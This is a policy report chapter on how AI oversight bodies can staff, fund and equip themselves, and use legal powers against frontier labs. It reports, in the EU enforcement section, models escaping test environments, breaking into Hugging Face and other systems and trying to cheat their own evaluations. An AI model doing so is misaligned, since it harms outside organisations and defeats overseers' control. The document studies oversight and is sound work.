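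A serious AI crisis would probably involve a lab, and many of the best reservists would work for that lab or its competitors. The institute warns that employers may resist releasing staff when they are most valuable to the company. It also expects conflicts over stock, since few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of service. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar dispute over Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit that has recruited executives from Meta, Palantir and other technology companies. A country setting up an AI reserve should therefore recruit mainly from universities, defence laboratories and security firms, and use lab employees as witnesses who explain their own systems.

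### Auditors and who pays them

Private auditors and non-profit evaluators are the closest substitute for an overseer's own staff because they can bring a complete team. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take weeks or a few months, and that one at the next level would cost about $1 million or more. As of January 2026, outside evaluators usually worked through a public interface or had brief access before release, rarely for more than a few weeks, and labs decided how much the evaluators saw.

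An auditor chosen and paid by the lab has a reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gathers evidence on this from other fields. Vehicle owners who can choose their emissions tester tend to return to those who pass their vehicles. In a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before. HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, commissioned an audit of its own product, controlled its scope and made people sign a confidentiality agreement to read the results.

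Raji and colleagues' best evidence is a two-year randomised trial of pollution auditors, which Esther Duflo and other economists ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in the control group chose and paid their own auditors, as usual, and these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central payment achieved by itself. Measuring chimney emissions is also easier than measuring a model's intentions. But the trial is still much stronger evidence than anything available on AI auditors.

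From this and similar research, Raji and colleagues conclude that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay for the audit. For frontier AI, a government could charge each lab a levy and assign the auditors itself. The labs would still bear the cost, but no auditor could lose a client by finding a problem. Brundage and colleagues also discuss levies and payment by insurers. They don't yet recommend a single model, but at their two highest assurance levels they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

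METR deals with the problem by not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Donors fund it, although the companies give it free model access and computing credits. A lab therefore can't threaten METR's salaries, but it can withhold the next model or insist on a veto over publication, as Anthropic did for the October 2026 review. Removing that kind of dependence would take a legal right of access, so a central fund would not be enough.

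The pool of auditors is also very small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide do this specialised work full time, and the same people and organisations appear repeatedly. SecureBio had a contract with the American centre before it won its European one. The University of Cambridge lists Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo and Charlotte Stix as members of the EU panel, and all three also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. Nobody did anything improper, but a second opinion is worth less when it comes from the first expert's co-author. Contractors recruit from this pool too, so their prices include some of the pay gap.

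Many of these people own lab shares or may want a lab job later. Brundage and colleagues think that excluding everyone with shares could leave too few qualified auditors. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and disclose indirect interests, such as funds that own its shares. Everyone else on the audit would disclose any equity. They also want a waiting period before people move between labs and audit firms, in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent lab employee could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question.

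This compromise is reasonable for a document review or a routine test. It is weaker for an alignment safety case, where the narrow technical question may decide the outcome and the lead auditor may not know enough to overrule the subcontractor. An overseer could reduce the risk by asking a second specialist, who holds no shares in that lab, to answer the same question independently.

Rules that limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client are harder to apply when there are so few labs to audit. Financial auditors often treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that audited only five labs, for equal fees, would get 20 per cent from each, and would need at least seven such clients to keep each below 15 per cent. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold, or auditors with plenty of other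 work. If a central fund paid the auditors, the threshold would matter much less.

The European Commission bars members of the EU panel from working for or contracting with any AI provider during their term. Members must also declare their investments and the past five years' employment, consultancy and research funding, and the Commission publishes the declarations. But owning shares does not automatically disqualify a member. Because lab shares can be worth a lot, the office should at least keep shareholders off any task that concerns a company whose shares they own.

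### Nuclear safety's "intelligent customer"

In all of these arrangements, the overseer must know what to ask for and be able to tell whether it has received it. Von Knebel warns that a regulator that borrows expertise without building its own can become more dependent over time. Delegated aircraft certification is the best-known example of this.

British nuclear regulation has a standard for keeping companies able to judge their contractors' work. Companies that run nuclear sites buy in a great deal of design, maintenance and safety analysis. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses them, expects each one to remain an "intelligent customer". The company has to understand why it needs the contractor, specify the work, supervise it and review the results technically. It stays responsible for safety whatever the contractor did. The organisation has to keep this ability even if its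 most skilled employee resigns. Operators also keep a record of the posts and skills they need to run the site safely, and must assess the effect on safety before cutting them.

The rule is aimed at operators, but the International Atomic Energy Agency asks something similar of regulators. They may take outside advice, but they remain responsible and need enough competence of their own to make informed decisions.

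Suppose an AI overseer wants to know whether a model helps novices to make a dangerous chemical. An intelligent customer would handle the contract like this:

1. **Need.** A chemist identifies the step that usually defeats novices, because a test of anything easier would show little.
2. **Specification.** A statistician sets the number of participants and a comparison group that has only a search engine. The chemist decides in advance which result would be worrying.
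3. **Supervision.** A machine-learning engineer reads some transcripts halfway through, to check that the contractor is getting the model's best work.
4. **Review.** The engineer repeats part of the test and the statistician checks the analysis. An official then decides what to do.

A contractor may employ 20 people to study a model, while the overseer that hired it uses three specialists for part of their time. If those specialists don't include an engineer, the overseer may pay for a careful study of a badly prompted model and never learn that the prompting was bad. The overseer could also test the contractor by giving it a model secretly trained to have a particular dangerous skill and seeing whether the contractor finds that skill.

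### The smallest permanent core

The nuclear standard implies that an overseer should have at least two people able to judge outside work in each field where it buys any, though it does not set a headcount. With only one, a single resignation would leave nobody able to judge that work. The estimate below applies this two-person minimum to the illustrative 40-person unit and assumes that outsiders do most of the testing and analysis. The unit keeps enough lawyers and investigators to make decisions and bring cases, because a public body should not hand those jobs to a supplier.

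| Field | Permanent staff | Posts | Lab is the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 3 machine-learning engineers | 3 | 3 |
| Training and alignment | 2 alignment researchers, 1 training expert | 3 | 3 |
| Biology and chemistry | 1 biologist, 1 chemist | 2 | 0 |
| Security | 1 security specialist, 1 computer-forensics specialist | 2 | 0 |
| Experiments and manipulation | 1 statistician, 1 psychologist | 2 | 0 |
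| Law and investigation | 3 lawyers, 2 investigators, 1 compliance auditor | 6 | 0 |
| Contracts | 2 contract managers | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **20** | **6** |

Borrowing people could therefore halve the unit and cut the number of posts for which it competes mainly with labs from 13 to six. But the unit would still need all three posts that require frontier training experience, because if it hired outsiders for all of that work, nobody on staff could tell when they were wrong. A chemist and a biologist can only partly cover for each other, so 20 is a tight minimum. With one person in each technical field, the unit would shrink to 13 people, but a single departure could then leave it unable to judge a whole category of risk.

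The smaller unit might not be cheaper. Employing twenty fewer people at $150,000 each would save $3 million a year. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, that would pay for five to ten basic audits, or at most three at the next level. One of these deeper audits a year for each of five labs would cost at least $5 million. Unless the labs pay through a levy, an overseer should use outsiders for flexibility and rare skills, and hire staff for work it needs every week.

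A body with fewer than about a dozen people can't meet the standard across the full range of risks, however good its contractors are. It could specialise in one or two fields, or share technical staff with other countries' overseers. The EU's safety unit, with about 40 people, is large enough in principle, but it has six contract lots to manage, and its specialists could easily spend most of their time supervising suppliers rather than examining the labs.

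## Using legal powers to get evidence from the labs

Contractors, auditors and panel members can examine only what a lab shows them, unless a law obliges the lab to show more. Such a law can also reduce the expertise an overseer needs. An official who couldn't discover a model's dangerous abilities herself can order the lab to hand over its own test results. If she can't work out how the lab trained the model, she can ask the company, which risks a fine if it answers falsely. The law may also let her send in hired experts, or require the lab to show that a model is safe before selling it. The lab's highly paid staff then do work for which the overseer would otherwise have to hire similar people.

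### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The European Union has the fullest set of these powers. The Commission has been able to use them since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office handles most of that work.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition | What its staff still need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the documents a lab must keep, and any other information needed to check compliance | The request gives its legal basis, purpose and deadline | What to ask for, and whether the answer is complete |
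| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The documents were not enough, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk | How to run or commission a test |
| 93 | Require a lab to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To order risk reduction, a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation | Whether the evidence would survive a challenge |
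| 101 | Fine a lab up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The lab acted intentionally or negligently | How to prove the breach |

Article 91 of the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission request documents and information from labs, is the easiest power to use with a small staff. The Act already requires labs to keep a technical file on how they trained and tested each model. Under Article 55, makers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. An official can therefore start with the lab's own account and look for gaps.

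Article 92 goes furthest in letting the office rely on legal authority instead of its own staff, because the office can appoint outsiders and make the lab give them access. But when the aim is to check compliance, the office must first conclude that the documents were insufficient, and it takes some skill to recognise that a test report is inadequate when it looks thorough.

A lab with €50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion, about 32 times the AI Office's early funding. The same maximum applies to a lab that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An office with few specialists has to take many of a lab's statements on trust, which is safer if a false statement could bring a large fine.

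### California's "trust but verify" law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives the state much less power to get evidence. As passed in 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

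*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. Relying on the companies takes few government experts, but verifying their claims takes considerably more. The state has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports need attention first.

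California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 92 of the EU AI Act, so the state can't use it to insist on testing a model. Ramzanali and Lenhart report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that California will soon start designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks, and that Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Each state will still have to be able to judge the outside testers' work.

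The labs compete for people who understand these laws, as well as for engineers. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. But his co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI.

### Who has to show that a model is safe

Neither law generally makes a lab get permission before it releases a model, so officials can't withhold approval when a safety case is weak or confusing. An official at the AI Office who doesn't understand a safety case can ask for more information, but the model normally stays on sale in the meantime. The Commission can order a lab to reduce a systemic risk only if it has a serious and substantiated concern, so it has to show what is wrong with the evidence the lab must produce.

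A licensing system like the one for new medicines would let officials refuse to approve a model, but they would still need specialists. A reviewer who can't tell strong evidence from weak may block a safe model. She may also approve a dangerous one after months of pressure, because its safety case is long and she has run out of objections.

Even without licensing, a regulator could require labs to submit safety cases in a form that helps non-specialists. Anthropic used such a form in the misalignment section of its August 2026 risk report, which sets out the argument as eight numbered claims followed by a list of limitations. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Claim 6 is that, if such misalignment exists, the company is only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. An official who has never trained a model can see that the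 argument depends heavily on claim 3, since claim 6 offers only modest protection if claim 3 is wrong.

Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2 per cent chance of hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards work. The chance of both hidden misalignment and failed safeguards is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. If the true figure for hidden misalignment is 10 per cent, the result is 4 per cent. The official can see that this estimate matters and send a specialist to examine it, but she can't tell whether 2 or 10 per cent is closer to the truth. METR's specialist reviewers found that kind of question hard too.

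### The models UK AISI did not get

UK AISI has strong technical staff and good pay by public standards, but no statutory right to test anything. In September 2026 it lost early access to new American models, mostly because of a decision in Washington.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute when releasing a model. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week.

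Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows what UK AISI missed. Fable 5.1, the public release, is the same model with stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. UK AISI's testers could use Fable like any other customer, but only after release, and its safeguards would block some of the requests they most needed to try. METR did test the new model, and its findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's. METR has no legal powers either, so a lack of powers can't be the whole reason UK AISI was left out.

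Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

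The evidence that Anthropic complied with the request is fairly good, because the company had already kept Mythos 5.1 within the United States and said it was coordinating wider access with the US government. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that the institute would not get the new models from either company, but neither had confirmed this. The US official described the request as policy for every new frontier model, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with that model.

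The request fitted a pattern of US government control over who could use new AI models. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 October, 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

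A British right to test would have helped in some of these cases. The White House only made a request, so a company with a legal duty to British testers would have had good reason to decline. But Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so a law that made testing a condition of sale there would not have covered the model. If the US government had used export controls again, the companies would have faced conflicting laws and would very probably have obeyed the American one.

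British ministers have so far relied mainly on persuasion. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also raised a conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic but planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told another committee that the government was still considering the "full range of potential interventions".

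The government still had no new testing law to announce on 30 November. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), it asked the labs to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, though a lab can decline that help.

The September episode is good evidence that skilled staff and decent pay don't secure access. We can learn little from it about British powers, because a foreign government caused the loss of access and then apparently reversed it. It also doesn't show whether the institute's pay is high enough, because salaries didn't affect what happened.

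### The EU AI Office's first months of enforcement

The EU AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but lower pay and a safety unit of about 40 people. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm had found the office very cooperative before August, but that the tone then clearly changed. In the requests, the office assumed that companies had used the time to prepare, and it asked makers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

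The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on the models. It filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which was still empty in September 2025.

In July two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and Stan reports that they were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

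The companies may have a legal defence. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's powers. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could reply that an agent inside another company's live systems was operating in those conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which may not cover break-ins that nobody intended.

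The Commission may do better to ask whether each model was already on sale when it was tested. If it was, an exemption for work before a model reaches the market fits much less well, and the lab's continuing duties under Article 55 would probably apply. If the companies' reading is correct, the office would have no right to demand answers about a break-in during a pre-release test, however skilled its engineers were. Either way, the office needs good lawyers for this more than it needs former lab researchers.

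A small, modestly paid unit can evidently start using strong powers quickly, but it is less certain that it can use them well. Sending a lab a request is easy, but it is harder to notice what the lab's scientists left out of a long reply.

### CAISSI and the White House

CAISI shows how little good staff can do when their institution is unstable. ABC News reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as acting director since then. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

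Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that a White House office had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees, or deference to the industry, could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and money. It is unclear how much influence the White House has over individual findings, because the sources were anonymous and the arrangement is informal. The centre publishes nothing, which makes it very hard for outsiders to find out.

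Higher salaries would not have kept a director the government had decided to fire. They might have slowed other departures, but people who join a testing institute partly to inform the public may also leave when it stops publishing.

CAISI lacks powers of its own, but its parent, the Commerce Department, restricted Anthropic's models in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the government lifted the restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, less accountable and less stable than rules made under a statute. In October the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, but this will achieve little unless someone competent reads the reports.

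### Why three cases can't settle the question

| Body | Staff and pay | Own legal powers | Political position | What happened in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff; relatively high public pay | No right to test | Government support at home; dependent on US policy for access | Lost early access to at least one model; reportedly free to receive models again in October |
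| EU AI Office | About 40 in the safety unit; lower pay | Documents, evaluations, restrictions, fines | Part of the Commission | Sent its first requests; formal investigations reported as imminent |
| CAISSI | Very small budget; departures | None | Close to the White House; no permanent director | Published no reports |

The table doesn't establish that legal powers matter more than pay. The three bodies differ in at least four ways: pay, powers, politics and independence. Even if each of these had a fixed effect on success, many different sets of effects would fit three cases equally well. The outcomes also can't be compared on a single scale, since they include losing access to a model, sending a letter and ceasing to publish.

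Changes within a single body are more informative. The EU office had roughly the same staff and salaries in late August as in July, but it had gained enforcement powers and moved from friendly supervision to formal demands. That is decent evidence that the powers changed its behaviour. UK AISI's staff, pay and powers barely changed between August and October, while its access apparently disappeared and then returned as American policy changed. CAISI's case is harder to interpret because it lost leaders and other staff in the same year that it stopped publishing and moved closer to the White House.

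None of the three raised its pay sharply while everything else stayed the same, so none of them tests what better pay would achieve.

### Poor questions and unread answers

One objection to relying on legal powers is that an ignorant regulator will ask the wrong questions and misunderstand the replies. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, notes that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. This example supports the view that legal powers need staff, but it is much weaker evidence that the staff need expertise equal to the industry's, since an inspector could find out how long a child worked without being able to build a spinning machine.

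Labs are harder to inspect than mills, partly because they decide what counts as relevant. Martino Lena argues that with access alone, the AI Office would still judge labs by the labs' own criteria. Enforcement relies largely on the voluntary Code of Practice, under which labs are asked to justify many decisions but have wide discretion over what they describe and how. She proposes that the office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where a lab has to make a value judgement. Every lab would explain its decision at each point, and the office could compare the answers and question labs whose answers differ markedly from the rest.

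This makes good use of scarce specialists, because a few people who know how labs work could write the list and generalists could then use it with every lab. Labs might respond with boilerplate that reveals little, but that would be easier to challenge if a competitor had answered properly.

An ordinary investigator can also learn to ask better questions. A lab asked how it contains its models during tests can simply send its policy. It is more useful to ask which tests since January could reach the internet, and how the lab knows the list is complete. That question would have targeted the weakness in Anthropic's first search for incidents. An investigator doesn't need experience training models to ask it, though it helps to have read about the earlier failure. Whistleblowers can also make the office's questions more specific by telling it which records to request.

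Whether the office has enough staff to read the labs' answers depends on what it asks for. If 12 labs each sent 500 pages, the six-person documents team in the illustrative unit could read them in about a week and a half, at 20 pages an hour each. Raw logs would take far longer. One person would need nearly five years to read one in every thousand of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, at a minute each. An overseer should usually make the lab do the search and explain its method, then check a sample.

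The threat of a fine depends on expertise too. Suppose hiding a bad test result is worth S to a lab, the overseer would detect it with probability p, and the fine would be F. Looking only at the money, hiding it is a bad bet if

pF > S

If hiding a result saves a lab €100 million and the fine is €1.5 billion, the overseer needs to detect about one case in 15 to deter it. If it would detect only one in 100, the expected fine is €15 million and the lab gains by hiding the result. At California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, even certain detection would not be enough, although the lab's reputation would also suffer. Better staff raise the chance of detection, and the legislature sets the fine. A larger fine can partly make up for weaker detection, and vice versa, but no fine deters labs if the overseer never detects anything.

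Testing powers also create risks for the overseer that uses them. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that UK AISI was among the organisations that reported incidents in the summer of 2026. In these incidents, AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. A regulator that makes a lab give it access to a dangerous model needs staff who can contain that model.

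### Inspectors inside the labs

Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs. Inspectors based there could see staff make decisions as they happen, including the decision to stop testing. They would also build expertise by learning current methods from the people who use them.

Stationing two inspectors in each of five labs would be expensive for a small office. It would take ten people, a quarter of a 40-person unit, and most would be posted to California. Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act give the Commission access to information and models but no express right to station people on a company's premises, so the EU would need a new law or the labs' consent.

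Working beside lab staff every day also raises the risk of regulatory capture. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, normally reassigns them within seven years. AI inspectors should probably be reassigned much sooner, since there are few labs and their job offers pay so much.

Anthropic has made a voluntary version of the same promise. In September 2026, a few days after it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. This could give them excellent access, and Anthropic deserves some credit for offering it. But a company that invites evaluators in can usually choose them and can ask them to leave, so a legal right of entry would matter most when the company no longer wanted them there.

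### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want the US Congress to create an expert agency with authority over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They contrast this with Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of FINRA, the private body that oversees American securities brokers. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised Hassabis's proposal, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

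A FINRA for AI could help with pay. Industry fees fund FINRA, so it doesn't have to follow civil service salary scales, and an AI body funded the same way could offer much more than CAISSI can. But Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with those laws and that supervision, the campaign group Better Markets found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI body that had the fees but lacked similar laws and supervision could hire excellent examiners, but it would still depend on the labs for income and access.

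## Budgeting for computing power and AI tools

Salary comparisons leave out the AI each researcher uses, which is a large and growing part of what a lab spends on her. Agents now write code, run experiments and monitor training runs for her. An examiner with the same skills and pay would get much less done without them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own staff, valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day. That figure uses list prices, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains, so it is what an outside customer would have paid for the same work. Over 220 working days it comes to

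$2,400 × 220 = $528,000 a year

A typical OpenAI researcher uses AI worth 2.7 times UK AISI's top advertised salary for technical recruits, which is about $196,000 a year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day, or about $5 million a year. Giving each of the 27 technical specialists in the illustrative 40-person unit as much AI use as OpenAI's median researcher would cost $14.3 million a year, more than CAISSI's entire budget.

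The level of use an overseer would have to match is also rising quickly. An earlier report in the same series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, gave a median of just over $600 a day in mid-August, a quarter of the October figure. Emberson finds the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. This growth can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply the bill by about 4,000. But after even two more months of it, an overseer that had matched OpenAI in October would have a quarter of what the lab was using.

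### Why the list price may overstate the lab's cost

OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't have to pay itself a profit margin. A recent price cut suggests that list prices can be far from costs. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent, about five weeks after announcing it (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). The cost of running the model probably didn't fall that far in five weeks, so either the first price was well above cost or the second was below it. If list prices were five times the cost, the $528,000 would fall to about $106,000.

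But chips that run a researcher's agents can't serve customers or train the next model at the same time, so using them costs the lab more than the electricity. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and infrastructure staff, so the median is hard to compare with what an examiner needs.

An overseer's budget should use the list price, because that is what most overseers have to pay. Bodies like METR, which accept free credits from the labs, are an exception.

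People inside the labs clearly think the money is well spent. OpenAI reported a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. That share of the illustrative unit would be 16 posts. The result suggests that an overseer that spends nearly its whole budget on salaries and almost nothing on AI has the balance wrong. It is not reason enough to cut 16 posts, because the question was hypothetical and the respondents do a different job.

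### How a small test budget hides a capability

A shortage of computing power does the most damage in testing. To keep tests affordable, testers usually cap how many tokens a model may use on a task. Tokens are the short words or pieces of words in which models read and write text. Until late 2025 the cap seldom changed the result much, because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it.

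In March 2026 UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, reported that this was no longer true for hacking tasks. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, they ran frontier models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private tests. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

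The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points for each of the 4.6 doublings. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to determine the exact rates.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, explains that the tokens an agent needs for a task grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying ones for an overseer. One of AISI's tests, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who could afford only 10 million would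 have seen every model fail, even in a properly run test, and reported that none could carry out such an attack.

Summary measures also depend on the token budget. AISI estimates the longest hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14, a gap that paying the tester more would not have closed.

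Not every test needs a large computing budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on research-level mathematics and on a set of very hard exam questions, but barely changed on medical questions, even with over 600 times the usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code.

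An evaluator with little money can still report honestly by plotting success against tokens used and checking whether the line has gone flat. If the line is still rising at the cap, the right finding is "no success within 10 million tokens", which is much weaker than "the model can't do this". AISI is trying to work out the smallest budget at which a failure is informative.

These tests are fairly inexpensive. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and its most expensive under $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 hacking tasks in AISI's later suite would cost around $3,550 per model. Longer tasks would cost more, because AISI expects an agent to need billions of tokens for work that takes a human a week. At the same price per token, an attempt that used 5 billion tokens would cost at least $1,000.

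An overseer also needs its own computers for some work, such as studying the internals of a model whose weights it holds. Gardhouse and colleagues found that UK AISI has dedicated, priority access to national supercomputers. They also found that the EU AI Office's plan for computing power is unclear and that the AI Act gives no clear guidance. They add that renting from commercial cloud providers could be a security problem when tests involve powerful models and sensitive data.

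### What a small team could hand to AI

One hope is that AI will make up for the people an overseer can't hire. Much of the work in the illustrative unit is reading, searching and running things repeatedly, which agents do cheaply. The 6,000 pages of lab replies in the earlier example would take six people a week and a half to read. They come to perhaps 4 million tokens, which would cost about $20 to put through Claude Opus 5 at its July price.

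OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, though researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring a run is fairly similar to an overseer's work with logs, because both involve checking a lot of routine output for problems. Building a new test environment is closer to the coding that agents still mostly fail at.

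Anthropic ran the largest automated search described so far, checking 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had broken into other organisations' systems. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, reading them all with Claude Opus 5 would cost about $24 million. Scanning them with a model as cheap as GPT-5.6 Luna, then giving Opus only the 9.2 million that Anthropic's first scan flagged, would cost about $1.4 million. Even the cheaper approach would cost a seventh of CAISSI's annual budget, which is a good reason to make the lab run the search and pay for it.

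The search found all four known incidents, but four cases are weak evidence of its overall detection rate. A tool that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The evidence is weaker still because the four incidents had a common cause.

An overseer can measure a tool's detection rate by planting problems for it to find. If the tool flags all of 29 doctored transcripts of different kinds hidden in a large batch, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it catches more than nine in ten problems like those. This test is cheap, and an overseer should run it before relying on any automated search. It won't show how well the tool detects kinds of problems that nobody thought to plant.

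### Older models and borrowed tools

The labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. In October OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, and The Rundown AI observes that early access gives a lab's staff time to build their working methods around a new model before anyone else has it. The rise from 23 to 46 per cent gives a rough idea of how much a delay matters. An overseer whose tools were seven months behind OpenAI's would have agents about half as likely to finish a two-to-four-hour task.

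An older model is usually good enough for searching logs or comparing documents. Its age matters more when the overseer wants to know whether a new model is hiding something, since the older model may be less capable than the one it examines. The Commission's right of access for evaluations probably does not cover using the new model as a research assistant, so for now an overseer would have to negotiate for that.

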